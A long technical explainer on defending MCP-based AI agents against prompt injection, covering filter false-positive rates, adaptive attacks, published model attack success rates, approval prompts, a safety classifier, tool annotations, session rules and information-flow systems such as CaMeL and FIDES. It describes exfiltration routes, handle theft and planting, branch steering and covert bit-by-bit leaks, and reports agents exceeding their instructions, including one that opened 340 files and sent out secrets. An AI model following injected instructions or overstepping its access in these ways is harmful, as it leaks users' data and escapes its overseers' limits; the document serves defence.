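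The audit covers one system, so its numbers do not describe other filters. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's warning about comparisons applies more widely, because they found that six other published MCP defences each used their own test data and counting method. One of the six, MCPShield, wrongly denied between 2.35% and 29.41% of harmless servers, depending on which language model it used.

### Ten malicious texts among ten thousand

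In ordinary use, malicious texts will be much rarer than in a test collection. Suppose an organisation's agents read 10,000 tool results and 10 of them are malicious. Let *b* be the share of texts that are malicious, *d* the share of malicious texts that the filter flags, and *f* its false-positive rate. The share of flagged texts that are really malicious is then

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Here *b* is 0.001. With the audit's rates for the pipeline without the judge, counting referrals, the filter flags 9.5 of the 10 malicious texts on average, along with 1,169 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 0.8% of its alerts are genuine. The other rates from the audit give worse results:

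| Rates used | Malicious texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All texts, referrals and denials | 9.5 | 1,169 | 0.80% |
| All texts, denials only | 0.08 | 151 | 0.05% |
| Unwrapped texts, referrals and denials | 8.6 | 2,111 | 0.41% |

If the filter denies texts but nobody reviews the referrals, it blocks about 151 harmless results and will probably miss all ten attacks. If people review the referrals, they have to read about 1,030 texts, which takes about 17 hours at a minute each. Nine or ten of those texts are attacks, and a tired reviewer may approve some of them.

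Reviewers would have to read about 10% of ordinary traffic, since the pipeline referred about 10% of the harmless texts. The 68.5% figure is higher because it came from a collection in which most texts were malicious. Even 10% is too much for most organisations to review.

A more accurate filter would help a lot. For half of the alerts to be genuine, with detection unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 11.70% to about 0.095%. Among the defences for which Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's survey gives both a detection rate and a false-positive rate, MINDGUARD has the lowest false-positive rate, with a reported 0.9% alongside 91.2% detection. In this example, those rates would produce nine true alerts and about 90 false ones. MINDGUARD also needs data from inside the model as it runs, so a company that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot install it.

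### Attackers who know the filter

The CASCADE audit used a fixed set of attacks. An adaptive attacker can get a copy of a filter, test different wordings in private, and send only one that passes. Even without a copy, an attacker can learn from failed attempts, as Levi did in GitLost.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules). They adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers. Most of the defences were originally published with attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

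The study is more than a year old and does not measure the success rate of attacks against today's models or filters. It does show that blocking most attacks on a fixed list is poor evidence that a defence will hold up once attackers have studied it. A filter can still be worth having because it stops careless attackers and makes the others work harder to find wording that passes the filter and also gets the model to follow it. Getting the model to follow such wording has become considerably more difficult.

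### How well current models resist

Developers can train the acting model to ignore injected instructions. For example, they can give it tasks in which a document or tool result contains a planted command, and reward it for completing the user's task instead. The SecAlign method trains the model on pairs of answers, one following the user's instruction and one following the injected instruction, so that it learns to prefer the first. Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source, with tool results near the bottom. Invariant Labs suspected that such training was one reason its WhatsApp attack was harder to carry out through a message than through a tool description.

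Trained resistance has two advantages over a separate filter. It doesn't send harmless text to a human reviewer, and the model has the user's request in its context. Trained resistance can still fail, and AI companies now report how often in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. The rates below are for models released in 2026.

VentureBeat reported the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 from the system card Anthropic released in February. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of a later Anthropic card, compares Claude Mythos Preview with other companies' models, including Google's Gemini. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the results for Claude Opus 5, which followed in the summer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers a 3 August update to the GPT-5.6 card.

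| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Most vulnerable Gemini model tested | ART benchmark | 100 | 75.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ART benchmark | 100 | 4.8% |
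| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection tests | Average per attempt | 3.77% |

The tests differ too much to rank the companies against each other, and the Gemini figure comes from a competitor's document. Companies have since released newer models, such as the one described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

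The attacker's success rate against Opus 4.6 rose from 17.8% with one attempt to 78.6% with 200. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt, so the attempts were far from independent. Some scenarios were breached quickly, while in about a fifth of them the model resisted all 200 attempts. The added safeguards prevented roughly a quarter of the breaches that would otherwise have occurred within 200 attempts, but the attacker still had better than even odds.

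Later Claude models did much better. On single attempts at the computer-operating test, Mythos Preview's failure rate was about 0.4%, roughly one-fortieth of Opus 4.6's. Opus 5 had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent faces, a model with a true failure rate as high as 2.3% would still have no failures about one time in twenty. The phrase "may have solved" in The Decoder's headline is therefore suitably cautious.

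Models' resistance to prompt injection has improved unevenly. According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Anthropic's June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% against Opus 4.8. But Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and criticises Anthropic for mentioning this only quietly. Both can be true, since the result depends on the task and on which earlier model is used for comparison. Anyone upgrading a model should therefore check the rate for the kind of work the agent does.

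Tool calling is the kind of work most relevant to MCP. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. Its results also varied among the indirect routes. When the GPT-5.6 card first appeared in June, the security company NeuralTrust noted that Sol had a perfect robustness score of 1.000 for connectors, OpenAI's links to outside services, but 0.910 for function calls, which a model uses to call a developer's own tools.

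## Restricting the tool calls a model can make

A model that follows an injected instruction can only propose a tool call, which other programs then carry out or refuse. Suppose that, in the earlier example of an assistant with an email server and a web-fetch server, a message in the inbox has led the model to request a web address with private text in it. Up to three programs can stop that call:

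1. The host has the whole conversation and the list of connected tools. It can compare the call with the user's request and with earlier calls, and it can show the call to the user.
2. A gateway, if the organisation runs one, has the sender's identity, the tool's name and the arguments. It can apply one policy to many hosts, but it does not receive the conversation.
3. The server has the credential and the arguments. It can refuse anything the credential does not cover, but it has no information about the other servers in use.

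The current Model Context Protocol tools specification divides the duties as follows:

| Who | Duty | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls, sanitise outputs | MUST |
| Client | Treat a tool's annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | MUST |
| Client | Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show arguments before sending them, validate results, set timeouts, keep logs | SHOULD |
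| Host application | Show which tools the model can use and when it uses them, and let a person refuse calls | SHOULD |

Showing the arguments is the only duty in the security list that mentions exfiltration. It works only if the user reads them.

### Narrow credentials and narrow sessions

The server's access check works even if the model and the user both fail to detect an attack. A credential carries scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files or changing them. A server may also limit its tool list to what those scopes allow, so a host with a read-only credential need not receive the descriptions of tools that write. If the model guesses the name of an unlisted tool, the access check can still refuse the call. GitHub's MCP server has a similar read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on by March 2026, according to the Model Context Protocol maintainers.

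Many credentials grant more access than the task needs. According to the Model Context Protocol roadmap, existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. The maintainers plan to standardise how an agent gets its own identity and passes narrower authority to any agents it starts, but they have not finished this work.

File access needs limits too. Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, describes an agent that was assigned a routine usage report. It opened 340 other files, including stores of passwords and keys, and then sent secrets to an outside address. Pik, whose employer sells security software for developers' machines, warns that such leaks will become easier because MCP has deprecated Roots, a feature for telling servers which directories to work in. But Roots was still fully supported at the time, and its existence did not prevent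 the leak. A firmer limit is to run the file server under an operating-system account that can open only the project's directory.

A credential sets limits before a session starts, whereas Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session sets them during the session. The first call that names a repository determines which one the session can use, and the host or gateway refuses later calls that name a different one. A user can then use one credential for several projects by working on each in a separate session. A server that treats each request separately cannot apply the rule.

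### What argument validation can catch

Validation compares a call's arguments with the tool's schema. It can reject a call that has a missing field, a number out of range or a field the schema does not allow. In a June 2026 Internet-Draft (a working document that anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body), Mohiuddin tells servers to treat every argument as untrusted, because anyone who influences the text a model reads can influence the arguments it writes.

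These checks protect the server more than the user's data, because a valid string can contain a secret. The weather tool accepts any text as a location, so a hijacked model could enter a password as the location and send it to a malicious weather server.

A host could restrict a tool's location argument to a list of 1,000 cities. Each call could then convey at most log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. A random 16-character password drawn from the 94 printable keyboard characters contains about 105 bits, so leaking it would take 11 calls, enough to trigger a rate limit or an alert. The same restriction wouldn't work for a general web-fetch tool, which has to accept addresses that nobody listed in advance.

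### Do people read approval prompts?

Human approval is meant to catch harmful calls that the credential and the schema allow. The best data on whether it catches them comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97%.

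Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, which suggests that they read some things closely, although a person may reject a sound plan because they prefer another.

Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that directly tested attention to permission prompts. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

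The testers blocked only six commands that the classifier allowed, and approved 800 that it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so on these numbers having a person respond to every prompt adds almost nothing.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real developers would. Anthropic also published the results while making the classifier the default, and had a stake in the outcome of the comparison. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of them.

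Many users had stopped seeing the prompts, as Milanta and Beurer-Kellner had suspected when they discussed the Pacman attack. Anthropic found that 62% of users had switched the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Some users had also written rules that approve any command run through a language interpreter such as Python, which in practice approves almost everything.

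Users will read approval prompts only if the host shows fewer of them, so the host needs another way to decide which tool calls should trigger one.

### Letting a classifier decide

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews risky calls before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's explanations. Injected text therefore cannot reach the reviewer directly, whereas it could reach the CASCADE judge. However, the reviewer also cannot check where a call's arguments came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, for example, the reviewer cannot check whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it.

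The reviewer works in two stages. A fast check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one then reasons about the flagged calls. Anthropic's first post gives the results on three sets of calls:

| Calls tested | Error | Fast check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Attempts allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
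| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Cases allowed | 6.6% | 17% |

The slower stage removes most false alarms but also lets some real thefts through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise overwriting its history.

By August, Anthropic had given the reviewer more information, including whether the destination of a code upload or pull request is public or private. The simple permission check lacked this information in the Pacman attack. Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the reviewer with synthetic attacks before and after these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had already studied some of those attacks, but the reviewer also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed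 in a set that Apollo had kept back.

After three blocked calls in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. An attacker who gets the agent to keep trying may therefore have a call reviewed by the user, who is the weaker reviewer, though the repeated blocks also give the user a reason to look closely.

### What tool annotations tell a host

A host can also sort calls by their tools' annotations. MCP defines four that describe behaviour:

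| Annotation | Question it answers | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something, instead of only adding? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the call with the same arguments? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does the tool deal with an open-ended set of outside parties? | Yes |

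By default, a host should treat an unlabelled tool as one that can destroy data and reach the outside world. Many servers supply no labels, and the maintainers report that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, uses the labels to decide when to ask for approval. According to *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex may run a tool labelled read-only without asking if the user has chosen a permissive setting. It always asks before running a tool labelled destructive, even if that tool is also labelled read-only.

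The maintainers call the labels hints because the server writes them and nothing in the protocol checks them. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. When MCP's designers first discussed the labels, Justin Spahr-Summers, a co-creator of the protocol, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The designers decided that clients must distrust labels from untrusted servers but can choose how much weight to give the rest. The maintainers point to network controls or sandboxing for a guarantee that a tool cannot leak data.

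A host can still act on any label that makes it more careful, whoever wrote it, because a dishonest server benefits only from labels that make its tools look safe. Codex's treatment of contradictory labels fits this principle. Labels that are true but misleading are harder to handle.

### A rule for the whole session

A web-fetch tool retrieves a page and changes nothing, so an honest developer marks it read-only. They also mark it open-world because it can contact any site. But the URL it requests can contain private text, which the request sends to that site.

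Under a rule that automatically approves read-only tools, the email theft succeeds. A rule based on the session's history stops it. Once any tool has returned private data, the host refuses every open-world tool for the rest of the session:

| Call | Approve read-only tools | Block outside tools after a private read |
|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox | Allowed | Allowed, and the host records that private data has entered |
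| Fetch an address containing text from the inbox | Allowed | Blocked |

The maintainers give almost the same rule as an example of what a policy engine could enforce. Enforcing it doesn't require recognising the injected text or finding the secret in the address, but it does require knowing which tools return private data. None of the four annotations records that, so somebody has to list those tools for the host. The host must also count any private document the user pastes in as private data.

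The rule blocks some legitimate work. If a user asks the assistant to find a supplier's email and then check the supplier's website, the host will refuse the second step. It could ask for approval instead. Users are more likely to read an approval prompt carefully if it appears only when private data could leave than if it is the fiftieth that day, although Anthropic's experiment did not test this arrangement.

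The rule is also hard to apply to the Pacman attack. The maintainers concede that "external" can mean outside the company's network or merely outside the user's machine. If GitHub's tools count as internal, the host allows the pull request that leaked the data. If they count as external, reading one private file blocks every later GitHub call, including a read of the next private file. The danger depended on whether the destination repository was public, but a single label for the whole tool cannot distinguish public repositories from private ones.

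`openWorldHint` also combines two different risks, reading strangers' text and sending data out. A draft of the maintainers' post, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes a possible `egressHint` for tools that can transmit data, such as email or file-upload tools. This would let a session with private data keep using some outside sources. But the developer of a web-fetch tool might in good faith omit the label because the tool is meant to retrieve pages, and that would reopen the original gap. To prevent this, the definition would have to cover any tool whose calls can carry data out, whatever its purpose.

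*MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) summarises a different session rule, proposed by Tim Kellogg, in which the agent avoids mixing red and blue tools. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it takes an action that an attacker should not be able to trigger. Kellogg used a language model to label about 200 tools from written criteria.

If opening a pull request counts as blue, the Pacman agent could not have opened one after reading a stranger's issue, whether or not it had touched private data. This rule also prevents sabotage, which the private-data rule does not cover. But it would also stop an agent from fixing bugs that strangers report. A web-fetch tool is a problem here too, because it is both red (it brings in untrusted text) and blue (it can send private text out).

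### SEP-1913: labels on the data itself

Both session rules label whole tools, but GitHub's file-reading tool can return public code in one call and private code in the next. SEP-1913, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would let servers label the result of each call. Morrow's summary in the discussion of a related proposal, SEP-1862, lists labels for sensitive data, private data, outside content and signs of malicious activity, along with a record of sources. If a search returned a mixture, the server could label each item separately.

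The labels would then follow the session. If *s* is the session's sensitivity so far and *r* is that of the newest result, the updated level is

*s*′ = max(*s*, *r*).

In the Pacman case, the public issue might leave the session at "low", and the first private file would raise it to "high". Reading more public code afterwards would not lower it. Yes-or-no labels combine similarly, so once any result is labelled private, the session is too. The host could then block a public pull request or ask the user before opening one.

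This is more precise than labelling tools, but reading one private file still restricts everything the agent does afterwards, even opening a pull request that contains none of that file's data. Avoiding that requires tracking taint on individual values. The servers would also supply the labels, so the labels are reliable only if the servers are honest. A dishonest server can still describe its own tool for sending data out as harmless.

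SEP-1913 is not part of MCP. The Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists it as a draft, and the protocol's index of final and accepted proposals did not include it in late November 2026. The interest group discussing it can only make recommendations, and had not settled whether tool responses should carry annotations at all.

The roadmap does not list SEP-1913 among the planned work for the March 2027 release. Unlisted work can still be included, but SEP-1913 has little time left. An older proposal needs a sponsor and a place in the queue before its next formal review, and the review period closes in mid-January, two and a half months before the release.

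In the meantime, developers can experiment with the Python code for the labels that kapil8811 offered in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, which includes a policy engine and an example for a medical clinic. An organisation that runs both its hosts and its servers can also put similar labels in MCP's general metadata field, but off-the-shelf hosts will ignore them.

### What a gateway can do without sessions

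A gateway can allow `search` and refuse `delete_file` using only the new HTTP headers, `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name`. Servers must reject a request whose headers and body don't match. Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warn in *The New MCP Specification* that if a server skips this check, an attacker can name a permitted tool in the header and call a forbidden one in the body.

A gateway that reads the body can make the comparison itself. It often has to read the body anyway, because the same tool can read a public or a private repository depending on its arguments. A server's developer can arrange for chosen arguments to appear in headers too, but must not do this with secrets, because every machine along the route can read the headers.

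Some gateways do more than route requests. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification describes a gateway that holds sensitive calls until somebody approves them, compares each tool's fingerprint with a saved one, and blocks or cleans suspicious responses.

The session rule is harder to apply at a gateway, which must now keep its own record of what the model has read. MCP's old session identifier would have been a poor basis for that record. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed the identifier, explains that ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications kept one session open from launch until exit. A gateway relying on the identifier would have lost its record of the private read before ChatGPT's next call, and would have carried the restriction into unrelated conversations in a desktop application.

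If a gateway groups calls by user instead, one private read restricts all of that user's conversations until the record expires. A conversation identifier from the host would be more precise, but the gateway would have to trust the host to supply it correctly. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, advises inspecting every call at the gateway. That is sound advice, but the gateway would also need a record of earlier calls to catch the email theft.

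Calls to the host's built-in tools, or to servers on the user's machine, may never reach a network gateway, so the host is the better place to enforce the session rule. The gateway can provide a second check on remote calls.

### Stolen and planted handles

The handles that servers now use to keep state between calls can identify things such as an open browser window or document. Because a handle is ordinary text in the model's context, injected instructions can target it in two ways:

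- Theft: the instructions make the model copy the handle into a public comment, and the attacker uses it to reach the user's open browser or document.
- Planting: the instructions supply a handle for something the attacker controls, such as a shared workspace, and the model saves the user's private notes there.

According to Kale, a handle that an attacker reads or plants is a valid credential, but this is true only if the server accepts the handle without checking who sent it. Alexander advises servers to check the handle and the caller's identity together on every call, much as a document-sharing service does with a link. MCP does not enforce this, because the protocol has no concept of a handle.

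Pik contrasts handles with the old session identifiers, which she presents as tied to a user or connection. Alexander found an exception in MCP's own Python SDK, where the session manager directed requests by identifier alone, without checking that the caller had created the session. The old identifiers did have the advantage that the model never saw them, so it could not be tricked into revealing them.

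Checking the caller's identity stops an attacker from using a stolen handle through another account, but it may not stop planting. If the attacker has invited the user to a workspace, the user has permission to write there, so the server receives an authorised request to save the notes. This is the confused deputy problem again, because the theft relies on the user's own access.

A host could refuse any handle that the server had not issued earlier in the same conversation. But nothing in MCP distinguishes a handle from other text, so the host would need a separate rule for each tool, and these rules would block legitimate requests to reopen earlier work. Showing the user what the handle refers to is simpler. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of an approval prompt that displays the name "Production" beside an environment's identifier. If the prompt also named a workspace's owner,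 the user could notice an unfamiliar owner.

Servers that don't require a login can check only the handle. Alexander recommends giving these handles at least 128 random bits and a limited lifetime. The random bits prevent guessing, but a model can still copy the handle into a message, and anyone who obtains it can use it until it expires.

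## Tracking data and isolating untrusted text

Once a session has read private data, a session rule blocks every call to an outside tool, even if the call contains none of that data. Information-flow control, a method from the 1970s, is more selective because it labels each value separately and checks the labels of the values in each call.

### Labels that follow the data

Each value has two labels. The trust label records whether an attacker could have influenced the value, and the secrecy label lists the people who may read it. When a model or program derives a new value *z* from two others, *x* and *y*, the new value takes the stricter label of each kind:

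- *z* is trusted only if *x* and *y* are both trusted.
- Only people who may read both sources may read *z*, so readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each document has a label listing who may read it. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text that draws on both. Engineers call a label that spreads in this way "taint".

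Before a tool call runs, software checks the labels against a rule for that tool. A strict rule for `send_message(recipient, body)` requires the recipient to be trusted and to be one of the body's permitted readers.

Suppose Alice wants her assistant to send someone a summary of some project notes. Only Alice and Bob may read the notes. An outside supplier wrote parts of them, so they are untrusted. The summary inherits both labels. Whether it goes out depends on who the recipient is and where the name came from:

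| Alice's request | Recipient | Recipient's trust label | May the recipient read the summary? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Send it to Bob" | Bob | Trusted | Yes | Allowed |
| "Send it to Carol" | Carol | Trusted | No | Refused |
| "Send it to the project lead named in the notes" | Bob | Untrusted | Yes | Refused |
| The same, after an attacker edits the notes | The attacker | Untrusted | No | Refused |

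The third refusal is a false alarm, since Bob is the project lead. The second is debatable, because Alice chose Carol herself. A looser rule could treat her choice as a decision to share the notes.

### Separating the planner from the reader

A language model complicates this scheme because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a given word of its output. The safe course is to give everything the model writes the labels of the whole context. If Alice's assistant reads the notes and then writes "Bob" as the recipient, that name counts as untrusted, and the rule blocks even her first request.

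The solution is to keep the notes away from the model that makes the tool calls. Willison proposed such a split in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. A planner receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A reader processes untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the text and passes it between them. Alice's first request would work as follows:

1. The planner calls the tool that fetches the notes. The software stores them under the name `notes` and shows the planner only that name.
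2. The planner asks for a summary of `notes`. The reader writes one, and the software stores it as `summary`.
3. The planner calls `send_message` with "Bob" and `summary`. The software checks the labels, fills in the text and sends the message.

If the notes contain an instruction to send them to an attacker, the reader may try to follow it, but the reader can only produce text, so the recipient is still Bob.

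The split does not protect the request that relies on the notes to name the project lead. The reader has to extract the recipient from the notes, so an attacker who edits them can redirect the message without changing the plan. Preventing this requires labels as well as the split.

### CaMeL: a program written in advance

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines the split with labels. The planner writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, working from the user's request. For Alice's riskier request, the plan might look like this, in a form adapted from an example by Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*:

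```python
notes = read_document("project-notes")
lead = ask_reader("Who leads the project?", notes, EmailAddress)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise these notes", notes, str)
send_message(lead, summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tags every value with what CaMeL calls capabilities, which record the value's Sources (where it came from) and Readers (who may read it). Before each tool call, a policy function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their capabilities, and then allows or denies the call.

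In the last line, the sources of `lead` include the notes, so a policy that requires a trusted recipient denies the call, whichever address the reader extracted.

CaMeL checks each call only when the interpreter reaches it, so a long plan can fail at the final step after many model and tool calls. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before anything runs. If a path would break a policy, the extension describes that path to the planner, which can repair the plan. Because the check simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

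Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL can complete differ widely. The usual test is AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises CaMeL's results there as nearly all attacks eliminated with comparable task performance. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much higher cost from its own run of CaMeL's released code:

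| System | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 29 of 97 (30%) | 195 of 629 (31%) |
| SecureClaw | 59 of 97 (61%) | 356 of 629 (57%) |

None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival system, who had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, so the 30% figure may understate what CaMeL can do.

The planner's ability matters a great deal because the planner has to write a working program without seeing the data. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested nine models as planners for agents that operate a computer and found that performance depended mainly on the planner. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) therefore expects the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

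### FIDES: hiding only what would taint the planner

FIDES, the Microsoft system in Costa and colleagues' paper, uses a planner that chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does. After each tool call, the software compares the result's labels with those of the planner's context. It hides the parts with stricter labels behind variable names and shows the rest, so the planner might see an email's date but not its body.

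The planner can use a hidden value in three ways:

- It can pass the value to a tool unread.
- It can ask the reader a question about the value. The answer goes into another variable.
- It can inspect the value, which puts the text into its context and taints everything it writes afterwards.

FIDES can also label a value by type. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, which is too little to hold an instruction. A policy may therefore let the planner make sensitive calls after seeing such an answer, but this exemption does not cover free text.

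Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o as the model and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES, and 20 against an agent that dropped unneeded tools at the start. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent. The checks provide the security, and hiding text from the planner lets it complete more tasks with the checks on.

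The share of harmless tasks completed with OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, shows this:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% | 84.0% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, with checks | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 60.8% |

The 16% gain that the paper highlights comes from comparing the last two rows. FIDES scored lower than an agent with no checks, by about 23 percentage points with o1 and 34 with the weaker GPT-4o.

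Two choices in the test favoured FIDES. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that an AgentDojo attack used, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly labelled as trusted. Their policies also checked whether the decision to call a tool was trusted, but not whether its arguments were, so the message Alice asked to send to the project lead would have gone to the attacker, because the decision to send it came from her. A rule that also checked the recipient would have stopped this but blocked more of the harmless tasks.

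### When the next step depends on the text

Some tasks require the planner to know what a document says before it can choose a tool. Costa and colleagues put 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks in this category, along with 10% of travel tasks, 43.8% of banking tasks and 42.9% of Slack tasks. If FIDES completed every other task and none of these, it would score 56.2% in banking and 57.1% in Slack. With o1 it scored 56.2% and 54.3%, so a better model could add little there without looser policies. In workspace and travel, it fell well short of the equivalent limits of 95% and 90%, mostly because the model made mistakes.

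Many of the blocked banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Prompt injection also relies on the agent following instructions in the data it reads, and the policy cannot distinguish the two cases.

A yes-or-no answer helps with simpler cases. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The planner has the reader check for a request and receives only the answer. If it is yes, the reader extracts the details, and the planner passes them to the calendar tool unread. An attacker could create a false appointment but could not make the agent use a different tool. This method doesn't work for a request to complete everything on a to-do list, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

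CaMeL's planner can write both branches of such a decision in advance, but it cannot add steps after reading the emails. An attacker who controls the emails can still influence which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this Branch Steering and tests separate defences against it. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker can trigger any branch in the plan.

### How labels spread

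Labels tend to become stricter as an agent works. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the example of Alex, who asks an agent to answer some emails. One is from Priya and contains confidential sales figures. Another is from Marco, who may not see them. Once the agent has read both, the permitted readers of anything it writes are

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent can no longer reply to Marco without approval. This stops it from passing on the sales figures, but it also blocks a reply that merely thanks Marco for his message. After a few more emails from different people, the agent may be unable to write to anyone but Alex.

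Labels spread even faster when software tracks whole programs. Argus, the system in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), works inside the operating system. If a command reads a secret file and returns output to the agent, Argus marks the agent and every command it later starts as tainted. For the rest of the session, the agent and those commands may send data only to destinations that follow from the user's request. Argus catches secrets that the model copies into a new command, but it also restricts commands that have nothing to do with the secret.

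Variables slow the spread by keeping most text out of the planner's context. A user can also start a new session for an unrelated task.

### Leaks and falsehoods that labels miss

FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers data that the agent copies into a call but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent visits one page of a website when a private message mentions a merger and another page when it doesn't, the site's owner can learn about the merger from which page was requested, even though the address contains no private text. Costa and colleagues left this channel open because closing it would effectively ban every publicly visible call after a private read.

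In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) measured a similar leak. Their test tool either contacted an outside service or stayed silent, depending on one bit of a secret. Against a weakened version of their own defence, the tool leaked a 64-bit secret in 64 calls, although every request contained only permitted data. At that rate, leaking the random 16-character password from the earlier example would take 105 calls. A rate limit or an alert might catch that many, but leaking news of a merger would take only one call.

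*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies a related weakness in CaMeL's use of Python. Errors can change which line runs next, which makes it hard to guarantee where information flows.

Labels also do not prevent untrusted text from making an answer false. One AgentDojo attack tries to make the assistant recommend a place as worth a visit. The false recommendation changes no tool call and reveals no secret, so FIDES allows it. A policy could require every answer to use only trusted text, but then the assistant could not summarise a stranger's email. The host can instead tell the user that the answer draws on untrusted sources.

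### Asking the user for an exception

When a rule blocks legitimate work, the software can ask the user to allow it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this changes how researchers should measure the drawbacks of information-flow control. Published tests compare a protected agent that gets no approvals with an unprotected one that may do anything. Many products already ask users to approve sensitive actions, and labels can show which requests are unnecessary.

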